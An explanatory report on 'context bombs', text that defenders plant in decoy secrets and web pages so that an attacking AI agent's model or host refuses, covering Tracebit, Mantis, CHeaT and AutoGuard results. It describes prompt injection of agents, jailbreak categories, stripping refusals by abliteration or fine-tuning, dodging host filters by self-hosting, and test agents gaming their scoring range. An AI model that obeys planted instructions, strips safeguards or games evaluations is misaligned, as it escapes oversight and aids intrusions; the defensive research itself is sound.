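# Defences that rely on other developers' AI models to refuse

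## How a defence can depend on the attacker's AI model refusing

An *attacking agent* is an AI model that carries out a cyberattack using tools and a control program. The model chooses a command, the control program runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time. The strongest agents can take over a company's cloud account in minutes.

The companies that build leading AI models train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. Some defenders now try to use that training against attackers. They plant text on a forbidden subject in their own systems, where an intruder's AI agent is likely to read it, and hope that the agent's model will refuse to continue. Such text is a *refusal trigger*. The technique's popular name comes from *Context Bombs* (2026), by Tracebit, a security firm that sells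 decoys for catching intruders. Malware authors had already used refusal triggers to try to stop AI tools from analysing their code. In October 2026, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* extended the name to traps that do not depend on a model refusing, such as false leads that waste an agent's time.

Unlike a firewall, which the defender configures, a refusal trigger depends on another company's decision about its own product. That company made the decision for its own reasons and could change it.

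### The three parties

A model's suppliers are its *developer*, which trains it, and its *host*, which runs it on servers and sells access. One company often does both, as Anthropic does with Claude. If the model is *open-weight*, anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the host may be the developer, an unrelated firm or the attacker.

The attacker picks the model, writes its instructions and builds or borrows the control program. An attacker who rents access from a host is that host's customer.

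The defender owns the system under attack but has no contract with any other party involved. It usually cannot tell which model is attacking it, and it has no control over the attacker's instructions to that model. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes how this rules out an otherwise promising defence. Tracebit had found that an agent warned of possible deception was much less likely to reach the worst outcomes, but the warning had to go into the agent's instructions, which defenders do not write. Defenders do write the contents of their own files, databases and password stores, which the agent must read to make progress.

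### One attack, step by step

Tracebit built a test range in an account on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with about 300 resources arranged to look like a corporate system, and planted ten exploitable weaknesses in it. An AI agent starts with the access keys of a low-privileged user. Its instructions are to act as a *red teamer*, a tester who plays the attacker, and to explore fully, do as much as it can without destroying anything, and stay stealthy where possible.

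In the run that Tracebit illustrates, the model is DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent requests a list of what is in the account's secrets store, where a company keeps passwords and keys, and gets back 21 names. It then requests the value of one secret, which is a *canary*, a decoy resource that alerts the defender when someone reads or uses it. No employee or program has a reason to touch it. Its value is not a password but a short text on a subject that DeepSeek's host does not allow.

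The control program adds this text to the running record of the attack, which is by then about 41,000 *tokens* long (a token is a word or part of a word). DeepSeek's host then replies with an error message about risky content, and the run halts. Meanwhile, Tracebit's monitoring has detected the read and alerts the defender.

The alert comes from a canary, a decoy that the defender controls, so it would arrive whichever model the attacker had chosen, but the halt comes from a filter in another company's data centre. Defenders want the halt because an alert alone leaves them so little time to respond. Cox reports that in Tracebit's earlier tests, the top models took their first critical action within 14 minutes on average, and canaries gave the defender a head start of roughly eight minutes. With a trigger in the canary, the share of runs that reached full administrator access fell from 57%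 to 5% across five models.

### Why planted text can affect the model

A stored password could interrupt the program that steals it if that program is a language model, because a language model does not separate the data it handles from the instructions it acts on. An ordinary script would copy the password and move on.

At each step the model estimates the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far, P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ). The attacker's instructions, the model's earlier output and whatever the tools have returned are joined in one sequence. Markers may label the parts, and training may teach the model to give some parts more weight, but the calculation has no built-in distinction between commands and data.

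*Prompt injection* is text in material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. If a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application, a model that screens CVs may follow it. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with *SQL injection* in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can fix this for good by passing user input through a channel that the database never treats as a command. A language model has no such channel, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated.

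Developers have still made progress in getting models to resist planted instructions. Some train models on an *instruction hierarchy*, which teaches them to favour instructions from trusted sources over other text that looks like an instruction. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk without removing it. The survey also describes a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which planted instructions succeeded about one time in four against an agent using GPT-4, which is now an old model. That success rate is a problem for a company that wants to protect its agent from planted text, but it is only moderately useful to a defender who wants planted text to work, because most attempts failed.

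Planted text can also cause a refusal without being mistaken for an instruction. A filter that scans everything entering a model will react to a forbidden subject even if the model would have ignored the passage. So a developer could make substantial progress against prompt injection and still leave some refusal triggers as effective as before.

### From planted instructions to planted refusals

Defenders first used planted text to give instructions to attacking agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduced Mantis, a system for defenders who don't know which model the attacker is using or where their own machines are vulnerable. Mantis runs decoy services next to the real ones, including a file server that accepts anonymous logins and a web login page with an obvious flaw. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis treats this as evidence of bad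 intent and adds an instruction to the server's next response. The instruction is invisible to a person looking at the screen, but the agent receives it because it processes the raw output.

Mantis then tries either to lead the agent into a fake file system with endless folders, where the agent uses up its owner's budget, or to get the agent to run a command that opens the attacker's own machine to the defender. The paper acknowledges that hacking back in this way raises legal problems. Pasquini and colleagues tested three agents, mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines, ten times per configuration. Without Mantis, the best agent succeeded about 95% of the time. With it, attackers' success fell below 3%, and Mantis achieved its own aim in about 95% of runs. When Mantis failed, it was mainly because the agent failed to break into the decoy and moved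 on to a real target, so it never received the planted text.

In that study, refusal was only an obstacle to the defence. When Mantis directly told an agent to run the command that would expose its owner's machine, the model sometimes recognised the command as malicious and refused, so the researchers had to disguise it.

A year later, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, proposed that defenders could use the same reluctance. Their framework, CHeaT, protected all 11 of their practice machines. It lists fifteen techniques for hiding from, detecting or stopping attacking agents, one of which is to trigger a model's safeguards. They list this technique separately from prompt injection, which only one of the other techniques requires in their scheme. They argue that the weakness will last because any model with safeguards responds to predictable cues, though this holds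 only for models that keep their safeguards. They also argue that a defender loses nothing by planting triggers, even without knowing which model the attacker uses.

### Four things that can stop the agent

"The model refused" can describe several superficially similar events. Different people control these events, and different changes stop them from happening.

| What stops the agent | Who controls it | What removes it | What the defender observes |
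|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal learned in training | The developer; for an open-weight model, also anyone with a copy | Fine-tuning or abliteration | Activity stops, or carries on if the model declines only the planted request |
| A host's runtime check | Whoever runs the model | Self-hosting, or a host without the check | Activity stops abruptly |
| A reserved test string | The developer that defined it | The developer's decision to withdraw it | Activity stops abruptly, on that developer's models only |
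| Obedience to a planted instruction | Nobody fully: the defender writes it, the developer's training affects whether the model complies | Training against prompt injection, or a control program that isolates untrusted text | Activity stops, or the agent takes the step that the text called for |

**Refusal learned in training.** *Refusal training* makes a model decline certain requests. The resulting behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so copies of the weights have it too. In one example from Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, a server's login message contained a question about explosives, and the model apologised and said it could not help. In another, the planted text was a note to staff forbidding security tests on the machine, and the model concluded that it had no authority to continue. The note gave the model a reason to abandon the attack, whereas the question about explosives gave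 it a reason to refuse an unrelated request. A model with better judgement could therefore decline to discuss explosives and continue stealing passwords.

Anyone who has a model's weights, including its developer, can remove or weaken its trained refusals by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new examples. *Abliteration* edits the weights directly to weaken the internal pattern associated with refusal. A *stripped model* is one that has lost most of its trained refusals through either method.

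A host's *runtime check* is a filter, separate from the model, that can block text or end a session. According to Anthropic's customer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, when the company's classifiers intervene, the response ends with a code that marks a refusal, and if Anthropic also runs the customer's agent, the session goes idle. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, rejects a request when the input or the model's output triggers a safety review, according to its *Error codes* page.

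Both notices go to the host's customer, who in an attack is the attacker. The defender gets no message from Anthropic or Moonshot and can only see that requests under the stolen credentials have stopped. Moonshot's page also advises customers to modify the prompt, and Anthropic's explains how to retry a refused request on another model. This is reasonable help for a legitimate business that has triggered a filter by accident, but it shows that the companies built these interruptions for their customers rather than for a third party who wants the session to stay stopped.

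A single planted text can keep disrupting a run after the first refusal, because a control program normally resends the whole conversation at every step. If the planted text stays in the conversation, the next request can fail for the same reason. In an earlier version of the page, Anthropic told customers that they must remove or update the refused turn before continuing.

**A reserved test string.** Anthropic once documented a fixed string that always made its models' responses end in a refusal, so that customers could check how their software coped. *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) compares it to the harmless file that people use to test antivirus scanners, and describes an agent whose session died each time it fetched a Wikipedia talk page where someone had put the string. The string was the most predictable of the four mechanisms because it required neither a forbidden subject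 nor any judgement by the model, but Anthropic has since deprecated it, according to *Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* (zabuqasem).

**Obedience to a planted instruction.** The model obeys an instruction to stop or go somewhere else, as the agents did with Mantis, without objecting to anything. Tracebit used this approach against Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, after Tracebit's refusal triggers had failed. Its *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* reports that a planted instruction to halt stopped both the original model and a stripped version in initial tests.

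Obedience can give the defender better evidence than refusal does. If the text sends the agent to a particular decoy and the agent turns up there, the defender knows that the text worked. After a refusal, the defender sees only that the agent's activity has stopped, which might equally mean that the control program crashed, that the attacker is switching to another model, or that the agent already has what it was sent to get. But obedience depends on a flaw that developers are working to remove. They generally want their models to decline dangerous requests and to ignore strangers' instructions, so progress on safety may make refusal more reliable as a defence and obedience less so.

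The planted text often combines a forbidden subject with standard prompt-injection techniques, such as an urgent note addressed to AI assistants. Tracebit found that this combination often worked better than the forbidden subject alone. If a model halts in a test, the halt alone therefore does not show which mechanism caused it.

### Changing the host and changing the weights

A model's "guardrails" can include both trained refusals and runtime checks, though discussions of this defence tend to treat them as a single thing that an attacker's model either has or lacks. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that the technique works only against agents with guardrails, and expects more attackers to use models without them as locally run models spread. The predicted direction seems right, but an attacker can lose one kind of guardrail while keeping the other.

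An attacker who rents an unmodified open-weight model from a host that filters content faces both the model's trained refusals and the host's filter. If the attacker downloads the same model and runs it on private hardware, the filter is gone but the trained refusals remain. If the attacker instead abliterates the model and runs it through a host that filters everything it serves, abliteration weakens the trained refusals, but the filter still examines each request because it is not part of the model. An attacker escapes both only by running a model stripped of its refusals on a machine without filters.

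An attacker has fewer options with a closed model such as Claude Opus. Without the weights, the attacker can't abliterate the model or move it to another machine, so the developer and the hosts it authorises keep control of both layers.

Tracebit states that it designed its original triggers to set off providers' runtime checks, and its successes with Chinese models came when it reached them through Chinese providers. An attacker running DeepSeek V4 Pro on private servers would not meet the error that ended the illustrated attack, because that error came from DeepSeek's service. The model's own training might still stop the attack, but a test through DeepSeek's service cannot show whether it would. Self-hosting the largest open-weight models requires expensive machines, but it requires no skill at removing safeguards, and many companies self-host models for reasons of price or privacy.

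The Qwen test shows how easily the two layers get confused. Both the original model and the abliterated version carried on after reading Tracebit's old triggers. As Tracebit points out, the test therefore gives no evidence that abliteration defeated the defence. There may have been no refusal to remove for those triggers in that setup. Someone who had tested only the abliterated version would probably have concluded that abliteration was the cause.

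### What it means to rely on another developer's refusals

A defender can plant a refusal trigger without relying on it. Let *L* be the damage an attack would do if uninterrupted, *r* the chance that the agent reads the trigger before doing that damage, and *s* the chance that reading it stops the agent for good. If we ignore partial damage, the expected loss from an attack is (1 − *rs*)*L*.

The defender has considerable control over *L* through ordinary security work, such as limiting what each account can do. It can raise *r* by putting the text where agents tend to look. The defender has much less influence over *s*. It can choose the wording, but the rest depends on how a developer trained the model, what filters a host applies, and which model and host the attacker picked. Any of these can change without notice to the defender.

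A defender relies on another developer's refusals to the extent that it accepts a larger *L* because it expects *s* to be high. A company that only adds a trigger to an existing canary hardly relies on refusals, because it would still have the canary's alert if *s* dropped to zero. A company that plants the same text relies on refusals heavily if it postpones fixing an over-powerful account, or decides that nobody needs to answer alerts at night, because it expects the triggers to stop intruders.

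Tracebit has sent mixed messages about relying on the attacker's model to refuse. When it launched the product in July 2026, it told newsletter readers that "the model's own safety guardrails become your defense", which comes close to inviting them to rely on those guardrails. In its research paper, Tracebit is more careful, calling the halt a roadblock and saying that customers would still want to investigate and contain the intruder.

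The careful version is easier to justify, partly because a defender who doesn't keep testing would first learn of a fall in *s* when an agent read the canary's text and continued its attack. If a host drops a filter or an attacker moves to private servers, neither the canary nor the defender's dashboards will change.

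## Choosing trigger text and testing whether it stops an attack

A defender planting a refusal trigger has to choose the text's subject, length and location. Testing whether the trigger stops an agent in the middle of an attack is harder, because text that makes a model refuse in a short chat often has no effect during an attack. Tracebit has tested triggers on attacks against a cloud account, and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues have done so on practice machines. Lee and Park (2026), in *AI Kill Switch for Malicious Web-based LLM Agents*, tested them on agents that misuse websites.

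### Subject

Tracebit looked for text on subjects that AI companies treat as unsafe but that it could tolerate storing in its own systems. It mostly avoided text about hacking, reasoning that an agent that has reached the decoy is evidently willing to hack. The subjects that worked depended on who supplied the model. References to dangerous biology stopped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Chinese models reached through Chinese hosts, Tracebit had most success with text in Chinese on politically sensitive subjects.

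That split makes sense if a host filters for what its own government and public worry about, but it causes a problem for a defender who doesn't know which model is attacking. Tracebit lists each model's results under the subject that suited it, so its averages seem to apply to a defender who matched the text to the attacker. A defender who planted only the biological text and faced an agent on a Chinese host would probably do worse, though Tracebit does not report by how much. Planting both texts in separate decoys would help, but an agent could read the wrong one first and finish its work before finding the other.

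Attackers who use a model with safeguards often disguise their requests, for instance as role play or academic research. Lee and Park counter this with planted text that describes the attack the model is really being asked to carry out. An employee who found such text would have little reason to be alarmed. But it works only if the model treats the task as wrong, and a model told that it is running an authorised security test may dismiss it. The main advantage of text on an unrelated subject, such as biological weapons, is that this cover story would not excuse it.

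### Length and placement

The length of trigger text depends largely on where it is hidden. Tracebit kept its strings short so they would fit where a cloud attacker looks, such as stored secrets, program settings, database columns and DNS records. Lee and Park hide theirs in web pages, which have plenty of room, and tell the model that drafts the text to make it as long and detailed as possible. Neither team reports comparing short and long versions of the same text.

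The evidence so far suggests that placement mainly affects *r*, the chance that the agent reads the trigger in time, rather than *s*, the chance that reading it stops the agent. When Lee and Park moved their text from the beginning of a page to the middle and then the end, GPT-4o's refusal rate stayed between 87% and 98%. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tried 17 kinds of location, including configuration files, file names and login messages, and found that location made little difference once the agent had read the text.

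Getting the agent to read the text looks fairly easy, at least in Tracebit's test range. Brucato's *Webinar* (2026) describes 951 attack runs against an account with ordinary canaries. In 95.9% of the runs that reached administrator access, a canary had already warned the defender. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (November 2026) reports 59 runs of ARTEX, an attack framework that people were already copying and modifying. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. Both results count contact with any canary, so a defender who puts trigger text in only a few canaries should expect a lower *r*.

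An employee may also come across the text. In early tests, Tracebit disguised its strings with base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance but models easily decode. The strings still worked in about 90% of cases. A host's filter might not detect anything objectionable until the model writes out the decoded version, so a defender who encodes the text should test the encoded form separately.

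### Why text that works alone can fail during an attack

Trigger text makes up most of a short prompt, but a 100-token trigger would make up about 0.25% of the DeepSeek run described earlier, which had 41,000 tokens of history.

Tracebit found that strings that caused a refusal on their own mostly failed at this stage. To find better ones cheaply, it built a *fuzzer*, a program that tries large numbers of candidate inputs. The fuzzer gave an agent routine maintenance jobs in a small simulated cloud account, where the agent would come across the candidates while working. Tracebit discarded most of the candidates and tested only the rest on the full test range.

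Tracebit does not isolate the cause of the failures, and there may be several. A trained refusal depends on everything in the model's context, and after an hour's worth of commands and outputs, nearly all of that text makes the model more likely to continue a technical job. Models also lose track of details in long inputs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave an agent one obviously valuable task and padded its task list with irrelevant ones. By 10,000 tokens, the agent's accuracy at choosing the right task had fallen from 100% to around 20%.

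A host's filter might suffer less from dilution. If it examines each new piece of tool output separately, the rest of the conversation doesn't dilute the trigger, but if it scores the whole conversation, the trigger is again a tiny part. The attacker's control program also matters, because it determines what each model reads. The three agents that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested send tool output to a summarising model with a separate record, and another model plans the next step from the summary. The summariser would see the trigger with little around it and might refuse. If it didn't, it could leave the trigger out of the summary, and the planner would never read it.

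Longer inputs can make models more likely to refuse. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' inputs with extra text and found that refusal rates shifted unexpectedly. The model that refused least often without padding refused nearly 40% of the time after 200,000 tokens of random padding, while GPT-5 refused very often at every length. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models questions that contained a false assumption. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of them at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Neither study tested planted triggers, and the refusals in the second were unrelated to safety, but the results make it hard to predict a trigger's effect in a long attack from its effect in a short prompt.

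Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, met the same difficulty when it studied attackers who plant comments in malicious code to persuade AI reviewers that the code is safe. Its first tests used 2,000-token snippets and suggested that the comments mostly backfired. Cloudflare then acknowledged that these tests had not covered longer contexts or comments scattered throughout the code.

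### Tracebit's July 2026 test

Tracebit took the five most capable attackers from its earlier canary research and ran them in the AWS account described above. The account's ten weaknesses opened ten attack paths. An agent could, for example, collect stored passwords, give an identity it controlled full administrator rights, or set up a back door that would outlast the session.

The 152 runs covered two conditions. In the baseline, the account contained no decoys. In the other, Tracebit added one decoy secret with a trigger as its value and changed nothing else. Tracebit didn't warn the agents about deception in either condition. It scored the transcripts for the paths each agent completed and the damage each agent did.

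| Attacker | Outcome | No decoy | Decoy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | Administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Average of five models | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Average of five models | At least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Average of five models | Paths completed per run | 1.53 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator access | 93% | 0% |
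| Gemini 3.1 Pro | At least one attack path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least one attack path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | At least one attack path | 80% | 22% |

The rows for individual models report two different outcomes, so readers can't use them to rank the models. Gemini's result is the clearest, since it completed no path once the trigger was in place. Opus never reached administrator access, but it may still have had lesser successes. Kimi was the weakest of the five at reaching administrator access and the least affected by the trigger.

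The trigger was better at preventing severe damage than minor damage. Agents that attempted the most serious attacks nearly always explored enough of the account to read the decoy, but some completed one or two smaller attacks before reading it. With the trigger in place, no model's median result went beyond moving between identities or reaching specific protected data. Every run that completed an attack path also set off the canary's alert.

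### What the comparison leaves open

Tracebit's account with the trigger text also contained a decoy that the baseline lacked, so the fall from 57% to 5% combines the effects of both. A decoy could plausibly disrupt an attack without any trigger, because it takes time to investigate and an agent that recognises it may become more cautious. Tracebit had earlier found that agents warned of deception did less damage, which supports this possibility.

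Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) gives indirect evidence that the decoy itself had little effect. In that October study, the baseline account already had ordinary canaries, yet 70 of 71 baseline runs reached at least one objective. The study used a different set of seven models, a two-hour limit and its own list of nine objectives, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the July ones. Even so, they make it unlikely that a decoy with an ordinary value would have stopped most of the July attacks.

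The treatment of failed runs is harder to assess. Tracebit dropped runs that failed for reasons it considered unrelated, such as exceeding the model's input limit or the model being unavailable. That is reasonable if runs with and without the trigger were dropped at similar rates, but a refusal trigger is meant to cause abrupt failures, and a block by the model's host can look like an outage. Dropping blocked runs by mistake would understate the trigger's effect, while dropping baseline attacks that failed because the agent overfilled its own input would make undefended attackers look more successful than they were. The October study excluded all refusals and host blocks, which suited its test of other traps but would remove the successful results from a test of refusal triggers.

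The selection of strings could also exaggerate their measured effect. Tracebit says it published the strings that still worked in the full range. If it tried several there and reported the best, some of their success may have been luck, and new runs with those strings would probably show a somewhat smaller effect.

The attackers that Tracebit did not test in July included OpenAI's models, stripped models, and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. Tracebit could attack with Opus 4.8 only because Anthropic had exempted Tracebit from its restrictions on hacking. An intruder without that exemption might run into those restrictions well before reaching any decoy, so the 93% baseline is for an attacker that faced unusually few obstacles.

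Finally, Tracebit had a commercial interest in the result. In its earlier canary study, Tracebit called AI attackers "an existential threat to a company like Tracebit", and it launched its trigger product in the same week as it published the July results. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Tracebit published its strings so that others could try them. But the company that sells the product also designed the account, chose the text and scored the attacks, which is a good reason to want an independent replication.

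### How much a small test can show

The 152 runs were divided among five models and two conditions, an average of about 15 runs per group. The rounded percentages fit groups of roughly that size. For example, 93% could be 14 of 15 runs, and 13% could be two of 15.

Suppose Opus reached administrator access in 14 of 15 baseline runs and in none of 15 runs with the trigger. If the decoy and its text had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one in ten million such experiments. So 15 runs of each kind are plenty to show that something stopped the attacks.

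They are far too few to show that the remaining risk is close to zero. If the agent's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that the data leave plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁵ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18

An agent that failed in all 15 runs might therefore still succeed about 18% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have an 86% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs.

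A defender can also use the formula to decide how many runs to do. Showing with 95% confidence that the attack's success rate is below 5% takes 59 runs with no successes, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. These figures cover only chance variation between runs of the same model in the same setup, so extra runs on Opus would not show how GLM behaves.

### AutoGuard: searching for the text automatically

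Lee and Park automated the search for trigger text with a system called AutoGuard, which hides text in a web page where agents can read it but human visitors don't see it. They tested it on three kinds of misuse: collecting personal details from a university site, writing divisive comments on news articles, and scanning a shop's site for weaknesses, which is the only one that resembles the early stages of a hack.

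For each task they prepared 300 malicious requests, using ten kinds of *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a forbidden request so that a model complies. They used 100 in each of AutoGuard's two phases and kept the last 100 for the final test.

In the first phase, GPT-5.1 drafts text aimed at one kind of jailbreak and one target model. AutoGuard inserts the draft into the page, runs the agent on it and has another model judge the response. A draft passes only if the agent refuses and also doesn't give the attacker what they wanted, because some models apologise and then hand over the data anyway. AutoGuard stores the drafts that pass and returns the failures to GPT-5.1 with feedback, until it has 100 candidates.

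Each candidate has worked at least once, against one model and one disguise. The second phase looks for a candidate that works against all of them. It treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and must divide a limited number of plays between learning the odds and using the best machine found so far. AutoGuard has 500 rounds. In each, it picks one candidate and tests it ten times, once against each kind of jailbreak and twice against each of five models. The candidate's reward for the round is

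*R* = (1/10) Σ *b*ᵢ (1 + 0.1 *M*ᵢ + 0.1 *J*ᵢ)

Here *b*ᵢ is 1 if the defence succeeded in test *i* and 0 if it failed. *M*ᵢ is the share of earlier attempts against the model in that test in which the defence failed, and *J*ᵢ is the same share for the kind of jailbreak used. If past defences failed 60% of the time against a model and 30% of the time against a jailbreak, a success against the pair counts as 1.09 instead of 1. The bonus is at most 0.2, so the ranking mostly follows the plain success rate, with a slight preference for candidates that stop models and jailbreaks that have been harder to stop.

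AutoGuard then scales the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and reduces the candidate's weight according to its loss, 1 − *R*. Each candidate's weight sets its chance of being picked next, so AutoGuard gradually stops testing poor candidates. A candidate with a low chance gets few tests, so AutoGuard divides its loss by roughly that chance to make each result count for more. After the last round, AutoGuard chooses the candidate with the highest average reward.

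Lee and Park compared the winning text with two simpler ones: a prompt injection written to look like a system message, and a warning about law and ethics.

| Planted text | Attack succeeded | Model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.2% |
| Prompt injection | 73.2% | 20.9% |
| Warning | 71.1% | 22.3% |
| AutoGuard | 9.1% | 80.9% |

Each row averages 1,500 attempts, with 100 requests for each combination of five models and three tasks, so chance explains little of the difference. The simple texts did so much worse on average that the search seems to have been worthwhile. An exception was GPT-5.1 on the task of collecting personal details, where the plain warning produced refusals in 86% of attempts and AutoGuard in 87%.

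The GPT-5.1 results also show why a test should measure whether attacks succeed as well as how often the model refuses. With AutoGuard in place, GPT-5.1 refused only 37% of requests to scan for weaknesses, but the attack success rate fell from 46% to zero because the model discussed security in general terms without finding anything an attacker could use. It refused requests for divisive comments more often, at 45%, but the attack success rate was still 56%.

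The experiment is weaker evidence about attackers whom the defender has not anticipated. Lee and Park tested on new requests, but used the same five models they had used to select the text. Their agents also read a few web pages instead of working through a cloud account for tens of thousands of tokens, so there was much less earlier context to weaken the text's effect. They also tested GPT-4o by inserting the text into copies of real university and news pages as the agent read them, and refusal rates were about 97% or higher. Real pages are longer and messier than the test sites, but reading them is still very different from being in the middle of an intrusion.

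It is also unclear how much of AutoGuard's effect is strictly refusal. The winning text says it takes priority over the user's request and gives the model orders, and it also worked on a stripped model. This suggests that part of the effect is the model obeying a planted instruction.

### Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' results

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested CHeaT on a much wider range of text and locations. They wrote 249 payloads for their techniques and planted each in 17 kinds of location, which gave 4,233 items. They showed these to three attacking agents running on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and a separate model judged whether each item had its intended effect. For a safeguard trigger, the intended effect was to make the agent refuse to continue.

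Averaged over all the techniques in this test, the payloads worked between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. This average is a poor guide to refusal triggers because most of the techniques are false leads and other deceptions, which generally worked best. The paper charts the safeguard technique by model and location, but its discussion gives no overall rate for it. It reports that adding a prompt injection made safeguard triggers more effective but most other techniques less effective. That fits Tracebit's later experience of combining forbidden subjects with injected instructions.

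These tests assumed that the agent had already read the planted item, so they measured something close to *s* in the earlier formula and left out *r*. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that repeated encounters make up for failures: after an agent has met five randomly chosen traps, the defence succeeds more than 95% of the time, even against the model that resisted best. This calculation is persuasive for a mixture of different traps, but it would be too optimistic for five copies of the same refusal trigger, because a model that ignores the first will probably ignore the rest for the same reason.

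Their full test, on 11 practice machines, measured both whether the agent read the planted text and whether the text stopped the attack. An agent using GPT-4o attacked each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten planted items, and it never got into a defended machine. But on four of the 11 machines it had also failed to gain an initial foothold without the defence, so the results from those four can't show whether the defence works. The authors chose the ten items from the best-performing combinations of technique and location, without limiting them to refusal triggers, and they credit much of the effect to false leads. The result supports planting a mixture of traps, but it doesn't show that refusal triggers alone would protect a machine.

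### A test protocol

A defender or independent tester could add one condition, a decoy with an ordinary value, to answer the main question left by Tracebit's study.

| Condition | What the account contains |
|---|---|
| No decoy | Real resources only |
| Decoy only | The same, plus a decoy secret whose value looks like a normal password |
| Decoy with trigger | The same decoy, with the same name and location, but with the trigger as its value |

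If *p* is the attacker's success rate in each condition, the total effect splits into two parts:

*p*(no decoy) − *p*(trigger) = [*p*(no decoy) − *p*(decoy only)] + [*p*(decoy only) − *p*(trigger)]

The first bracket is the effect of having a decoy, and the second is the effect of the trigger text. Tracebit measured only their sum. If an agent succeeded in 93% of runs without a decoy, 85% with an ordinary decoy and none with the trigger, the text would account for 85 points of the 93-point drop. A tester with a larger budget could add a decoy that holds a harmless paragraph of the same length, since a secret that contains prose instead of a password may itself make an agent suspicious.

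Everything else should stay the same across conditions, including the model, the host, the control program, the attacker's instructions and the time limit. The host matters because a result that depends on one host's filter may not hold for the same model on another host. The tester should mix the conditions throughout the testing period, so that a change in the host's filter partway through doesn't affect only one of them.

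Each run needs a fresh account. In November 2026, Tracebit reported that agents in its own range had recognised a fake version of AWS, used footholds left by earlier agents and completed attacks that the scoring program did not detect. It now builds a clean environment for every run and gives each model its own control. Its standard is ten runs for each combination of technique and model. That is enough to detect a large effect, but if none of the ten runs succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%.

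The tester should choose the text before the test begins and not change it afterwards. A fuzzer or a system like AutoGuard can choose it in an environment that costs less to run, as long as the final runs are new. In those runs, the agent should find the decoy on its own after building a realistic history, and the tester should record the length of that history.

For every run, the tester should record whether the agent read the decoy, what it had achieved by then, what it did afterwards and how the run ended. The tester can then estimate *r* and *s* separately. Refusals, host errors and obedience to a planted instruction should be counted separately, because different changes would defeat them. The control program should also retry after a failure, as an attacker's would, because a refusal that lasts for only one request hasn't stopped the attack.

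The results should include every run. If a run fails for an apparently unrelated reason, the tester can calculate the success rate twice, counting the run first as a successful attack and then as a failed one. For example, if an agent never succeeds in 15 completed runs and three others crash, the observed success rate is between zero and three in 18, or 17%. In its advice on preventing cheating in AI evaluations, the US standards agency NIST recommends that evaluators who can't publish transcripts share their configurations and their method of reviewing transcripts. The same information would let an outsider judge whether a dropped run had failed for an unrelated reason.

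Some of the most important attacking models may remain impossible to test. In July, Fable 5's safeguards prevented Tracebit from testing it, and Tracebit was still seeking a way to test OpenAI's models reliably. By October it had OpenAI models in its range, but it was testing other kinds of trap on them. A defender has no estimate of *s* for a model that nobody has tested with the trigger, and it should not accept a larger *L* based on results from other models.

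## Estimating how easily refusals can be removed

To judge how useful a refusal trigger is against an open-weight model, a defender needs to estimate roughly how much effort it takes to remove the model's trained refusals, how many remain afterwards, and how much of its ability the model keeps. An attacker gains little from a model that never refuses if the editing has also ruined its ability to write code.

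### Why a small change can undo refusal training

A model acquires most of its abilities, including harmful ones, before its developer trains it to refuse. Refusal training changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so someone who wants to reverse it doesn't have to teach the model how to hack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) notes that attackers' fine-tuning often removes refusals rather than adding harmful knowledge. A few examples can be enough to remove refusals because the model already complies with nearly every ordinary request, and the examples only have to extend that behaviour to a few more subjects.

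Refusal training also seems to act largely on the first few words of a reply. A model that has started with an apology will most likely go on to refuse, while one that has started by agreeing will most likely answer, so fine-tuning that changes the opening tends to change the rest of the reply. This account of "shallow" safety training, which Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) cite in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, can't be the whole explanation. When Kuo and colleagues started a Llama model's replies with a few words of agreement, the share of harmful answers rose by only four to seven percentage points on three sets of test questions.

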